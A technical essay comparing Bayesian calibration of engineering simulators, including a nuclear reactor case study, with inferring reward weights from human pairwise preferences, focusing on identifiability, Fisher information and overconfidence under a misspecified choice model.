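# Inferring reward parameters from human feedback when the model of the human is wrong: what carries over from sensitivity-based calibration

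## Simulators and human raters: the same inference problem

Reward learning estimates what people value from the choices they make. Developers of language models seldom have a formula for a good answer, so they show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward function that gives every answer a numerical score. The unknown numbers in this function, such as how much each unit of accuracy adds to the score, are the reward parameters. Engineers calibrate simulators in a similar way, estimating the unknown constants of a computer model from measurements of the real system. They have found, in nuclear engineering among other fields, that data can determine a constant only if changing it visibly changes a measured output, and that a precise estimate can still be wrong. These findings raise the questions of whether anyone can learn a reward parameter that does not affect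 the observed choices, and whether anyone can trust the estimates of those that do if the model of the person choosing is wrong.

In calibration, an analyst who fits a wrong model gets wrong parameter values and grows more confident in them as data accumulate, according to the lecture slides *Inverting Imperfect Model*. This problem affects every model, because each departs from reality somewhere. A model of how a person chooses between two answers probably departs further than most engineering simulators do.

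### Calibrating a simulator

*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) defines calibration as estimating unknown simulator parameters from observational data. A simulator is a mathematical model together with the program that computes it. Its inputs include conditions x, which the experimenter can set, and parameters θ, which the experimenter can neither set nor measure directly.

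The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes an experiment in which Derek Bingham and Jason Loeppky dropped a wiffle ball, a light plastic ball with holes in it, from 21 heights, three times from each, and timed the 63 falls. The simplest simulator is the formula for a fall in a vacuum, time = √(2h/g). The height h is the condition, and the acceleration due to gravity, g, can be treated as the unknown parameter.

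Much of the calibration literature is Bayesian: it treats what an analyst knows about a constant as a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the analyst has looked at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data under each candidate value of θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution after the data have come in:

posterior(θ) ∝ likelihood(data given θ) × prior(θ)

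The likelihood comes from the analyst's model, so a narrow posterior shows that the data have ruled out most values of θ only if the model is right. This condition is easy to forget when reading a reported interval.

The usual practice before 2001 was to adjust the parameters until the output matched the measurements, then to predict with the fitted values. In that year Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a Bayesian alternative that keeps track of the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and also tries to correct for the faults of the simulator itself. In the simplified form that Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) give in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, their equation reads:

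measurement(x) = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

The noise is random error, different at every measurement, with an average of zero. The discrepancy is systematic. It is the gap between simulator and reality that remains even at the true parameter values, and it depends on the conditions. As O'Hagan (2004) puts it in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, no model is perfect, so correct inputs still produce somewhat incorrect outputs. (The original equation also multiplies the simulator by an unknown scale factor. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) treats that factor as one more calibration parameter, which makes little practical difference.)

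For the wiffle ball, the discrepancy is mostly air resistance. A fall of four metres takes 0.90 seconds in a vacuum. Suppose air resistance increases that to 1.00 seconds. An analyst who uses the vacuum formula without a discrepancy term can match that time only by lowering g from 9.8 to 8.0 metres per second squared. The formula then fits the fall perfectly, but the estimate of g is almost a fifth too low. Adding the discrepancy term makes a better estimate possible but doesn't guarantee one because, as Collins and colleagues warn, the data alone cannot separate the discrepancy from θ.

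Whether the wrong g matters depends on what the analyst wants it for. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, distinguish physical parameters, which have scientific meaning, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model work. A g of 8.0 is fine as a tuning parameter for predicting further falls of the same ball from the same height, but it is wrong as a physical parameter and will give wrong predictions for a steel ball. Li and Xiong also stress the link between true parameter values and extrapolation, since values that merely fit best inside the range of the data may predict badly outside it.

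### Inferring a reward from choices

Reward learning needs a counterpart to the simulator, a rule that turns a reward into predicted behaviour. This rule is the choice model. For comparisons the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes it as follows for a rater, the person who compares answer A with answer B:

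P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A, log[P/(1 − P)], equal r(A) − r(B). If the rewards are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. If A's reward is one unit higher, the rater picks A 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88% of the time.

The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The log-odds are then the weighted sum of the differences in features between A and B, so a feature on which the two answers agree drops out. To fit the weights, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigns to the recorded choices. The product is the likelihood, and the rest of the inference is the same as for gravity.

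People also reveal what they value through their actions, not only by comparing pairs of options. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and its most common choice model is Boltzmann rationality. In the notation of *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a person picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β × R(a)), where R is the reward and β is a rationality parameter. With β = 1, an action one unit better than another is 2.7 times as likely, and an action two units better is 7.4 times as likely. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity they always take the best action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this smooth transition from random to optimal choice among the model's practical advantages. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Reward-rational (implicit)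 choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea to corrections and even to switching a robot off, treating each as a choice that the person makes, often implicitly, in light of the reward.

Behaviour usually unfolds over many steps, so the analyst replaces an action's immediate reward with the expected total of present and discounted future rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists reached the same exponential formula separately. Its largest example is a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, which researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips to recover how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

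The two fields explain the randomness in the formula differently. Economists assume that the person chooses optimally but responds to circumstances the observer can't see, so the choices only look random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* attributes the randomness to mistakes, meaning that the person is unable to optimise. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, but the difference matters for inferring what the person values, because a hidden reason for taking the slow road, unlike a mistake, is part of the person's preferences.

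Rawat and Rust also explain why it is useful to infer the reward even when people's choices are already recorded. A machine can imitate those choices without a theory of what people want, but a machine that has the reward can act sensibly in situations the demonstrations never covered. This use is extrapolation, so reward parameters are physical parameters in Li and Xiong's terms. They must do more than reproduce the choices in the dataset.

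### What the data can determine

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if data can settle its value. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines this as different parameter values always leading to different distributions of the data. If two values lead to the same distribution, no analysis of the data can tell them apart.

A parameter is structurally unidentifiable if no amount of data of the given kind would determine it, even with a correct model. The ball's mass would be unidentifiable if it were added to the vacuum simulator, because heavy and light objects fall alike in a vacuum. In other cases, the data determine only a combination of parameters. In air, the fall depends on the drag coefficient divided by the mass, so doubling both leaves the predicted fall times unchanged. Drops of a single ball can therefore determine this ratio, but not the drag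 coefficient or the mass separately.

Both cases have close analogues in choice data. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on reward differences, so adding a constant to every reward leaves its probabilities unchanged. In the Boltzmann model, doubling every reward and halving β also changes nothing. Analysts handle this by convention, for instance by setting β to 1. Gaps in the comparisons are harder to repair. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that, for a fixed list of items, the comparisons must connect all of them. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, raising every poem's score by ten does not change the predicted choices for those comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a Bradley-Terry fit identifies reward differences only where comparisons exist.

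A parameter is practically unidentifiable if the data could determine it in principle but the dataset at hand is too small, too noisy or badly chosen. Judging this requires the parameter's sensitivity, which is how much the predicted data change when the parameter changes. Around the true value of g, an increase of 1 metre per second squared shortens a four-metre fall by about 0.046 seconds. If the stopwatch's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, more than twice that change, one drop barely constrains g.

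Fisher information combines sensitivity and noise. For a single parameter and normally distributed noise, each measurement contributes the square of the ratio of sensitivity to noise, here (0.046/0.1)² = 0.21, and the contributions add up. Sixty-three drops from four metres give about 13.3. The variance of the estimate is approximately the inverse of the information, so the estimate of g has a standard deviation of about 0.27. If all the drops had been from one metre, the sensitivity would have been half as large, the information a quarter as large, and the standard deviation twice as large.

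With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix whose inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates. Preston and colleagues analyze this matrix by direction, where a direction is a combination of parameter changes, such as raising drag and mass together. A large eigenvalue means the data determine the corresponding combination precisely. If an eigenvalue is zero, changing the corresponding combination does not affect the predicted data, and more measurements of the same kind leave the eigenvalue at zero.

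All these calculations assume that the model is correct. A model is misspecified if it cannot reproduce the process that generated the data, or can do so only at wrong parameter values. The vacuum formula is misspecified for a wiffle ball. Suppose again that all 63 drops are from four metres, and that air resistance lengthens the fall to 1.00 seconds. The analyst gets a g of 8.0 with a computed standard deviation of about 0.2, so the true value is nine standard deviations away. The Fisher information cannot reveal this error, because the analyst computed it from a formula that omits air resistance.

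There are many psychologically plausible ways for people to depart from the Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann models, and some are systematic, so averaging over many choices does not remove them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, nobody can infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That seems too strong for a reward with several parts, because an error about one feature need not change the inferred weight on another. But the paper is right that the choice model has to work for a known reward before anyone relies on it to infer an unknown one.

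### How the two problems line up

| Calibration | The falling ball | Reward learning from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental conditions | Height of the drop | Pair of answers shown to the rater |
| Calibration parameters | Gravity | Reward parameters |
| Simulator | Vacuum formula | Choice model |
| Discrepancy | Extra time due to air | Systematic bias of the rater |
| Measurement noise | Stopwatch error | Randomness of choice |

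The discrepancy row needs the most care. Statistically, the rater is the real system, like the ball, and the discrepancy arises because the choice model leaves something out. Calling the rater biased attributes that error to the person instead of the model.

Xing's model is the closest counterpart to the Kennedy-O'Hagan equation in the literature on comparisons. In it, the log-odds of a choice are a default term plus an attention multiplier times the difference in reward. The default term corresponds to the discrepancy and covers whatever sways a rater apart from the merits, such as the order of presentation, the format or a steady liking for familiar layouts. Kennedy and O'Hagan add the discrepancy to the simulator's output, whereas Xing adds the default term to the log-odds, before the logistic formula turns them into a probability. The attention multiplier resembles Kennedy and O'Hagan's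 scale factor, except that it can change from one comparison to the next. For example, a rater who skims may choose almost at random between two answers that differ a great deal.

Human raters' choices are binary, while most calibration methods assume a continuous measurement such as a time or a temperature. In *Calibration for Computer Experiments with Binary Responses*, Sung, Hung and colleagues (2018) studied an experiment in which a T cell touches a red blood cell and either sticks or does not. Because a simulated outcome and a laboratory outcome can differ by chance, they compared the underlying probabilities instead, and estimated the parameters that brought these closest together. In a test problem whose true parameter was 0.3, on a range from 0 to 1, the theoretical standard deviation of the estimate was about 0.04 with 100 binary observations. The estimates in simulations varied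 more, because the theoretical figure leaves out the error in estimating the probabilities.

Binary data don't allow a separate estimate of the noise, though. With three drops from one height, the experimenter can estimate the noise from the scatter in the times, separately from their average. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the analyst has to infer both the typical choice and its variability from that single proportion, and so measures reward in units of the rater's own randomness.

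The other difference is that one can rarely measure a true reward independently. A pendulum can confirm the value of gravity without any wiffle ball. Many calibration parameters are harder to measure, and Sung and colleagues wanted to infer theirs because they were difficult to determine with laboratory techniques, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. Xing defines the target as *deliberative* reward, the evaluation that whoever commissions the judgements would want from a rater who had processed all the relevant information. No instrument can measure that, and the nearest substitute is the judgement of a slower and better-informed rater, who may share the bias.

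### A running example

Suppose that a language model's answers differ in accuracy, length and protection of privacy, each measured on a scale where one unit is a noticeable step. People's true reward weights are 1 for accuracy, 0 for length and 2 for privacy, so length has no value in itself. If an answer is one unit more accurate than its rival but one unit worse at protecting privacy, its reward is lower by 1, and an unbiased rater would reject it 73% of the time.

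The raters, however, have a bias. They add 0.8 to the log-odds of whichever answer is one unit longer, perhaps because length looks like effort. Writing Δ for the difference in a feature between answer A and answer B, the process that generates their choices is:

log-odds of choosing A = 1 × Δaccuracy + 0 × Δlength + 2 × Δprivacy + 0.8 × Δlength

The analyst fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with three unknown weights and no term for bias:

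log-odds of choosing A = w₁ × Δaccuracy + w₂ × Δlength + w₃ × Δprivacy

The bias has a real counterpart in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed language models. Chen, Chiang and colleagues report in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that formatting and length play a significant role in how good a model seems to voters. Arena, the organisation behind the site, therefore adds the difference in response length and counts of headers and lists to its Bradley-Terry regression, so that it can attribute part of a model's success to these features. Arena concedes that what counts as a confounder, a feature that affects votes without being part of quality, is to some extent open to interpretation. A voter may actually want the longer answer. The example avoids this ambiguity by setting the true weight on length to 0.

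The data consist of 400 comparisons. The two answers differ only by one unit of accuracy in 200 of them, and only by one unit of length in the other 200. No pair differs in privacy. The analyst knows the features of every answer and which answer a rater chose in each pair, but not the true weights or the 0.8.

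## What the sensitivity result shows in engineering

In the running example, changing the privacy weight cannot change any predicted choice. Nuclear engineers have studied the same situation in a reactor simulator, where some parameters affect one measured output but not the others. In *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification*, Wu, Shirvan and Kozlowski (2018) measured how strongly each parameter affects each output, then checked how precisely the data determined each parameter. They concluded that data can identify a parameter only if at least one measured output is sensitive to it. Their results fit this pattern overall, but some of the posteriors are narrower than the data can justify.

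### The reactor experiment

The program TRACE simulates the flow of water and steam through a nuclear reactor. Its formulas for friction and heat transfer come from separate laboratory experiments, and users don't know how accurate the formulas are in a different system. TRACE therefore lets users multiply the formulas by adjustable factors, where a factor of 1 leaves a formula unchanged. Wu and colleagues kept the five of 36 adjustable parameters that noticeably affected the outputs they studied. P1008 scales heat transfer to the water before boiling, and P1012 scales it in the early stage of boiling. P1022 scales friction against the walls. P1028 and P1029 scale the drag between steam and water in the bundle of fuel rods and in the vessel, respectively.

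The data came from tests on a full-size fuel bundle, in which water boils as it rises. Instruments recorded the void fraction, the share of the channel's cross-section that steam occupies, at four heights. These four measurements are the responses, numbered here from the bottom up. Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018) describe the data preparation in a companion paper, *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*. They started with 86 tests at different pressures, flow rates, powers and inlet temperatures, and discarded eight with implausible readings. They used 59 of the remaining 78 to estimate the model discrepancy, then calibrated on the other 19.

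Each parameter had a uniform prior between 0 and 5, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 5/√12, or 1.44. The researchers measured identifiability by the posterior standard deviation. They ran 15 calibrations, one for each combination of the four responses, from each response alone to all four together.

### Sobol indices

Wu and colleagues measured sensitivity with Sobol indices, which divide the variance of an output among the uncertain parameters. To find a parameter's first-order index, an analyst holds it at one value, averages the output over the other parameters, and repeats this for other held values. The index is the variance of these averages as a share of the output's total variance:

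first-order index of θᵢ = Var(E[y | θᵢ]) / Var(y)

The total index adds the parameter's interactions with the others. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, for an analyst who knew every other parameter:

total index of θᵢ = 1 − Var(E[y | all parameters except θᵢ]) / Var(y)

Suppose an output is the product of two parameters, a × b, each uniform between 0 and 5. Each parameter has a first-order index of 0.43. The remaining 0.14 of the output variance comes from their interaction, because the effect of a depends on the value of b. Each total index is therefore 0.57.

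In TRACE, P1008 has a first-order index of 0.09 for the lowest response but a total index of 0.30, mostly because its effect depends on P1012. The other three parameters have almost no interactions. The indices depend only on the simulator and the priors, so an engineer can calculate them before seeing any measurements.

The table gives the first-order index of each parameter for each response, followed by the posterior standard deviation from calibrating with that response alone.

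| Parameter | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Deviation from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1008 | 0.0903 / 0.52 | 0.0507 / 0.65 | 0.0093 / 1.20 | 0.0008 / 1.28 | 0.21 |
| P1012 | 0.6875 / 0.15 | 0.2696 / 0.24 | 0.0320 / 0.61 | 0.0012 / 1.35 | 0.09 |
| P1022 | 0.0022 / 0.65 | 0.1442 / 0.48 | 0.1896 / 0.53 | 0.6285 / 0.44 | 0.18 |
| P1028 | 0.0006 / 0.51 | 0.4705 / 0.17 | 0.7483 / 0.29 | 0.0299 / 1.26 | 0.12 |
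| P1029 | 0.0000 / 0.77 | 0.0000 / 1.25 | 0.0000 / 1.22 | 0.3112 / 0.59 | 0.35 |

P1029 is the clearest case. Its index is zero to four decimal places for the three lower responses and 0.31 for the highest. Its standard deviation is 1.25 with response 2 alone, 0.59 with response 4 alone, and 0.35 with all four. Across all combinations, the deviation is between 0.31 and 0.59 in the eight that include response 4, and between 0.77 and 1.25 in the seven that don't. P1028 behaves similarly, with small deviations whenever the data include response 2 or 3.

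Wu and colleagues explain the pattern with a hypothetical response in which parameter A causes 99% of the variation and parameter B causes 1%. They argue that almost any value of B then fits the measurements about equally well, so its posterior stays wide. They recommend calculating the sensitivity indices first and calibrating only the parameters that matter to an available response.

A high Sobol index does not guarantee that data can identify a parameter. Preston and colleagues say that indices well above zero suggest a parameter may be identifiable, whereas indices near zero make reliable estimation unlikely. If a model's output is a × b, both parameters have large indices, but the data determine only their product. *Estimating Global Identifiability Using Conditional Mutual Information in a Bayesian Framework* (2023) uses a model of this form as an example of parameters that data can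 identify only together. Similarly, drops of a single ball determine only drag divided by mass.

### A parameter that narrowed without data

The second half of the rule, that an insensitive parameter stays uncertain, is exact when the parameter has no effect on the likelihood. Bayes' rule then multiplies the parameter's prior by the same number at every value, and rescaling restores the original prior. This holds as long as the prior treats the parameter as independent of the others, as it does here. P1029 should therefore still have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.44 after calibration with responses 1, 2 and 3.

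Calibrating on response 1 alone gives P1029 a mean of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 0.77, while calibrating on responses 2 and 3 together gives it a mean of 3.55 and a standard deviation of 0.99. The standard deviation from response 1 is barely half that of the prior. Either response 1 contains some information about P1029 despite the sensitivity index, or the calibration has introduced information that isn't in the data.

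The index could be misleading because it is a share of variance, whereas information depends on sensitivity relative to noise. If the simulator is linear, the priors and noise are normal, and the analyst knows the other parameters, the two quantities have a simple relationship:

posterior variance / prior variance = 1 / (1 + n × S × V/σ²)

Here S is the parameter's Sobol index, V is the variance of the response across the priors, σ² is the noise variance, and n is the number of equally informative measurements. In the imaginary response above, B has an index of 0.01. If the noise has a standard deviation 1% as large as the response's, V/σ² is 10,000, and a single measurement reduces B's standard deviation to a tenth of its prior value. If the noise and the response have equal standard deviations, the same measurement reduces B's by only half a percent. The argument that B must stay uncertain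 therefore holds only if the measurements are fairly noisy.

*Estimating Global Identifiability Using Conditional Mutual Information in a Bayesian Framework* proposes a measure that includes the noise. It is the average information gained about one parameter when the others are known. In the linear case, this is half the logarithm of the expression in brackets above. Because this measure treats the other parameters as known, the method needs a second one to detect pairs such as a and b, which the data determine only jointly.

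Low measurement noise could explain why P1029's standard deviation fell from 1.44 to 0.77. A reduction of that size requires n × S × V/σ² to be about 2.5. There were 19 tests (n), and the index (S) is below 0.00005 because it rounds to zero, so the noise would need a standard deviation of less than 2% of the response's. Measurement noise alone could be that small. The companion paper sets it at 2% of each reading, and many readings of response 1 are close to zero, so the calibration treats those readings as almost exact.

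But the likelihood also contains the error of an emulator, a fast statistical approximation to the simulator. Calibration required 50,000 evaluations and one TRACE run takes about 41 seconds, so Wu and colleagues trained an emulator on 380 runs and used that instead. For response 1, the emulator left about 3% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to an error of about 17% of the response's standard deviation. That error is roughly nine times too large for the explanation to work, unless the emulator was far more accurate in the tests that mattered most.

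The emulator could also have caused the problem. The unexplained 3% is several hundred times P1029's share of the variance, so an emulator with only 20 parameter settings per test could easily contain a small false dependence on P1029. Where the assumed error is too small, the calibration would then treat this false dependence as information. The sampling is another possible cause. The companion paper describes drawing posterior values in a long chain, each starting from the last, and keeping 4,000. That many independent draws would estimate the standard deviation to within about 1%, but a chain that moved slowly through the values of P1029 could have missed much of the range.

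It is unclear from the published numbers which of these happened, but the engineers could have checked whether response 1 changes at all by running TRACE itself a hundred times and varying only P1029. This would have taken a little over an hour. A similar check works for the privacy weight in the running example. If its posterior is narrower than its prior after 400 comparisons that never involve privacy, something in the calculation has gone wrong.

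A larger sensitivity index does not reliably mean a more precise estimate. The index for parameter P1028 is about 50 times as large for response 4 as for response 1, yet calibrating on response 4 leaves P1028 with a standard deviation of 1.26, compared with 0.51 for response 1. Calibrating on response 1 considerably narrows the estimates of all five parameters, including the three that hardly affect that response. This may be partly because its readings were assumed to have almost no noise, and the emulator may also contribute.

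The experiment supports the comparative claim that adding a response that depends strongly on a parameter usually makes that parameter's posterior much narrower. It doesn't establish a Sobol index below which a parameter can't be learned.

### Counting the same data twice

Wu and colleagues then ran a second round of calibration, using the posterior from all four responses as the new prior. All the standard deviations in the full calibration fell, with P1029's dropping from 0.345 to 0.238. They present this as evidence that informative priors improve identifiability, and recommend a few such rounds until the posteriors converge.

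Using an old posterior as a new prior is correct when the new data are independent of the old. But the second round used the same four responses, and the paper mentions no new tests, so each measurement entered the likelihood twice. For a roughly normal posterior that started from a flat prior, this doubles the Fisher information and divides the standard deviation by √2, or about 1.41. The standard deviation for P1029 fell by a factor of 1.45.

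The other reductions are larger, up to 1.68 for P1008, plausibly because the second prior kept each parameter's spread but dropped the correlations between parameters. The companion paper reports these correlations after the first round, including one of −0.83 between P1008 and P1012. If the second prior dropped them, it no longer allowed one parameter to compensate for another, and the posterior would narrow further. Under this assumption, double counting predicts the ratios in the last column, which are calculated using the published correlations and a normal approximation.

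| Parameter | First deviation | Second deviation | Reported ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1008 | 0.211 | 0.126 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| P1012 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| P1022 | 0.183 | 0.122 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| P1028 | 0.116 | 0.077 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| P1029 | 0.345 | 0.238 | 1.45 | 1.46 |

The match is so close that the second round almost certainly added no information. More rounds would keep shrinking the standard deviations, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the posterior would converge to a single point. After a hundred rounds, P1029 would have a standard deviation of about 0.035, still based on the same 19 tests. Wu and colleagues observe that further rounds concentrate the posteriors, and they stop at two. They advise iterating to reduce the risk of confident errors, but iterating would increase that risk. A developer who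 refitted reward weights to the same comparisons in this way would get the same false precision.

### Narrow and wrong

Wu and colleagues call a small standard deviation around a wrong mean "fake identifiability", or more generally, false confidence. They warn that an inaccurate prior or a poor choice of responses can cause it. Their example of a poor choice of responses is P1008, whose posterior mean is 1.39 without response 1 and 0.62 with all four responses.

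The example is weaker than it looks. The estimate of 1.39 has a standard deviation of 0.62, so the value from all four responses is only 1.25 standard deviations away. An engineer who reported 1.39 with that uncertainty would not have been especially overconfident. The comparison also assumes that the calibration with all four responses is right, but nobody knows the true parameter values, and the researchers preferred that calibration partly because its standard deviations are among the smallest. The experiment can therefore show how much the posteriors spread, but not how accurate they are.

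The companion paper contains a better example, though it wasn't written to illustrate this point. Wu and colleagues calibrated the parameters twice with all four responses, once with the discrepancy term and once without. Leaving it out made all five standard deviations smaller and moved some of the means a long way:

| Parameter | With discrepancy: mean (deviation) | Without discrepancy: mean (deviation) |
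|---|---|---|
| P1008 | 0.62 (0.21) | 1.53 (0.19) |
| P1022 | 1.41 (0.18) | 0.25 (0.12) |
| P1029 | 1.23 (0.35) | 0.43 (0.08) |

The two estimates of P1022 differ by more than five times their combined standard deviation, so the stated uncertainty of at least one must be too small. Both calibrations use the same simulator, priors and measurements, so their Sobol indices are also the same and could not have shown the engineers which estimate to distrust. Wu and colleagues prefer the calibration with a discrepancy term because the one without it overfitted when they tested its predictions. That is a good reason to use it for prediction, but better predictions don't show that its parameter values are right.

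### Fisher information when the true values are known

Artificial problems avoid this difficulty because whoever writes them chooses the true values. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (van Beek, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) uses three such problems to test whether expected Fisher information can diagnose which parameters the data constrain.

The method fits one statistical model to the simulator runs and the physical measurements together. It assumes that the measurements share one unknown set of parameter values, and that a measurement correlates more strongly with a simulator run the closer the run's parameters are to that set. In this model, the expected Fisher information measures how quickly these correlations change, relative to the noise, as the unknown values change. Inverting it approximates the posterior without lengthy sampling, but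 only near the best fit. The calculation also treats everything else in the model, such as the noise level, as known.

In the simplest problem, the true parameter is 0, its permitted range is −0.25 to 0.25, and the simulator lacks a constant that the real system has. Minimising the prediction error pushes the parameter to the edge of its range, because a term that should be zero then compensates for the missing constant. The method of van Beek and colleagues, which allows for a discrepancy between the simulator and reality, gives −0.04.

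The other two problems have two and three unknown parameters, respectively, and three responses each. The researchers varied the noise from zero to 25% of a response's range, adjusted it further so that it differed for each response, and repeated every calibration 25 times. They compared three ways of handling the noise: estimating one level for all the responses, estimating a separate level for each, and adding only the tiny amount needed to keep the calculation stable.

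To score the reported uncertainty, they divided the error of each estimate by its reported standard deviation. If the uncertainties are right, these ratios follow a standard normal distribution. The score is the distance between the actual distribution of the ratios and the standard normal, so lower is better. If the estimates had the reported spread but were centered four standard deviations from the truth, the score would be 4.

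For the first parameter of the two-parameter problem, with one estimated noise level, the score fell from 3.86 with noise-free measurements to 0.73 with the noisiest. The noisier measurements cannot have contained more information about the parameter. Van Beek and colleagues explain that the larger noise estimate widened posteriors that had been too narrow, and conclude that modelling noise can reduce overconfidence without making the parameter estimates more accurate. Modelling noise doesn't always reduce overconfidence, though. For the first parameter of the other problem, at 10% noise, the score was 5.6 with one estimated noise level, 5.5 with separate levels and 2.6 with the minimal amount.

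Adding responses had a similarly mixed effect. In the three-parameter problem, at 10% noise and with one estimated noise level, going from one response to all three reduced the typical prediction error from about 0.6 to 0.4 of the response's standard deviation, while the average uncertainty score stayed at about 2.6. With the minimal noise setting, predictions also improved, but the score rose from 0.7–0.9 to 1.6, so the reported uncertainty became less trustworthy as the data increased. Wu and colleagues measure identifiability by the posterior standard deviation, which could not have revealed this.

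Van Beek and colleagues also applied the method to a lithium-ion battery model with six parameters, using 383 simulator runs and three measured responses. The data constrained the reaction-rate constant tightly but the electrical conductivity only weakly. This helps in deciding what to measure next, but the true parameter values are unknown, and the researchers state that the method does not guarantee recovering them.

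A sound calculation can still give estimates far from the truth. In a version of the two-parameter problem with 20 measurements and 50 simulator runs, the Fisher approximation agreed reasonably well with a posterior obtained by sampling. The approximation gave means of 0.45 and 1.43, while sampling gave 0.52 and 1.46, and the approximate standard deviations were 14 to 18% smaller than the sampled ones. However, the true value of both parameters is 1. If the published variances are on the same scale as the means, each sampled mean is almost four standard deviations from the true value, and each approximate mean is more than four away.

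## Measure which reward parameters the choices can reveal

The reactor engineers needed hundreds of simulator runs and an emulator to find out which parameters affected which outputs. When the data are choices between pairs of answers, an analyst can do most of this with a short formula and the list of pairs. The formula holds only if the choice model is correct, so we assume for now that it is. In the running example, this means treating the raters' extra 0.8 for length as something they really value, so their weights are 1 for accuracy, 0.8 for length and 2 for privacy.

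### The information in a comparison

A stopwatch reading contributes the square of the ratio of sensitivity to noise, and so does a choice. Let p be the probability that the rater picks answer A, and let Δ be the difference between A and B in a feature with weight w. A small increase in w changes p at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ, which is the sensitivity. If picking A counts as 1 and picking B as 0, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). Squaring the sensitivity and dividing by this variance gives:

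information about w = p(1 − p) × Δ²

With several features, Δ is a list of differences, and Δ² becomes the matrix ΔΔᵀ. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. Comparisons are independent, so their contributions add up:

Fisher information = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this formula to decide which pairs of answers to show to raters. They apply it to the last layer of a neural reward model, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the earlier layers extract from the text. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) derives a version for choices among several items, which reduces to the same formula for two items.

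In the running example, each pair differs in one feature by one unit, so the information matrix is diagonal and the analyst can treat each weight separately. For the accuracy weight, p is 0.731 and p(1 − p) is 0.197, so 200 pairs give an information of 39.3. The standard error of each weight is one over the square root of its information.

| Weight | Pairs in which the feature differs | Information | Standard error |
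|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1) | 200 | 39.3 | 0.16 |
| Length (0.8) | 200 | 42.8 | 0.15 |
| Privacy (2) | 0 | 0 | None: the prior is unchanged |

The analyst learns slightly more about length than about accuracy because the raters agree less about it. If the 0.8 were a bias, the standard error would be just as small. The privacy weight does not affect the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior after 400 comparisons, and more comparisons would not change it.

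Because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, anyone learning from choices can also only learn so fast. With n comparisons between options that differ by one unit, the standard error is at least 2/√n, or 0.14 for 200 comparisons. Reducing the standard error for accuracy from 0.16 to 0.05 would take about 2,000 comparisons.

Calculating the information in advance is harder for choices than for stopwatch readings. The noise of a stopwatch doesn't depend on gravity, but p depends on the weights that the analyst is trying to find, so the calculation requires a guess at them. The guess doesn't affect which directions have zero information, because p(1 − p) is positive as long as no choice is completely certain, and those directions then depend only on the features. A developer can therefore find them before paying any raters. Li and Xu (2026) prove the general result in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators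 in BTL Model* that the choice probabilities determine the weights if and only if the sum of ΔΔᵀ over the pairs has no zero eigenvalue, after the analyst has imposed any known constraints on the weights.

Li and Xu's condition also relaxes the requirement that comparisons connect all the items, such as the poems and the recipes. If the score is a weighted sum of shared features, no comparison has to link the groups. Li and Xu give an example with four options and two features. One comparison is between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other is between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Choices in the first reveal the sum of the two weights and choices in the second reveal their difference, which together determine both weights. This assumes that accuracy is worth as much in a recipe as in a poem.

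### Nearly certain choices

A feature can differ in every pair and still be hard to learn about if one answer is always much better than the other. When one answer's reward is higher by 5, raters choose it 99.3% of the time and p(1 − p) is 0.007, compared with 0.25 when the answers are equally good. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

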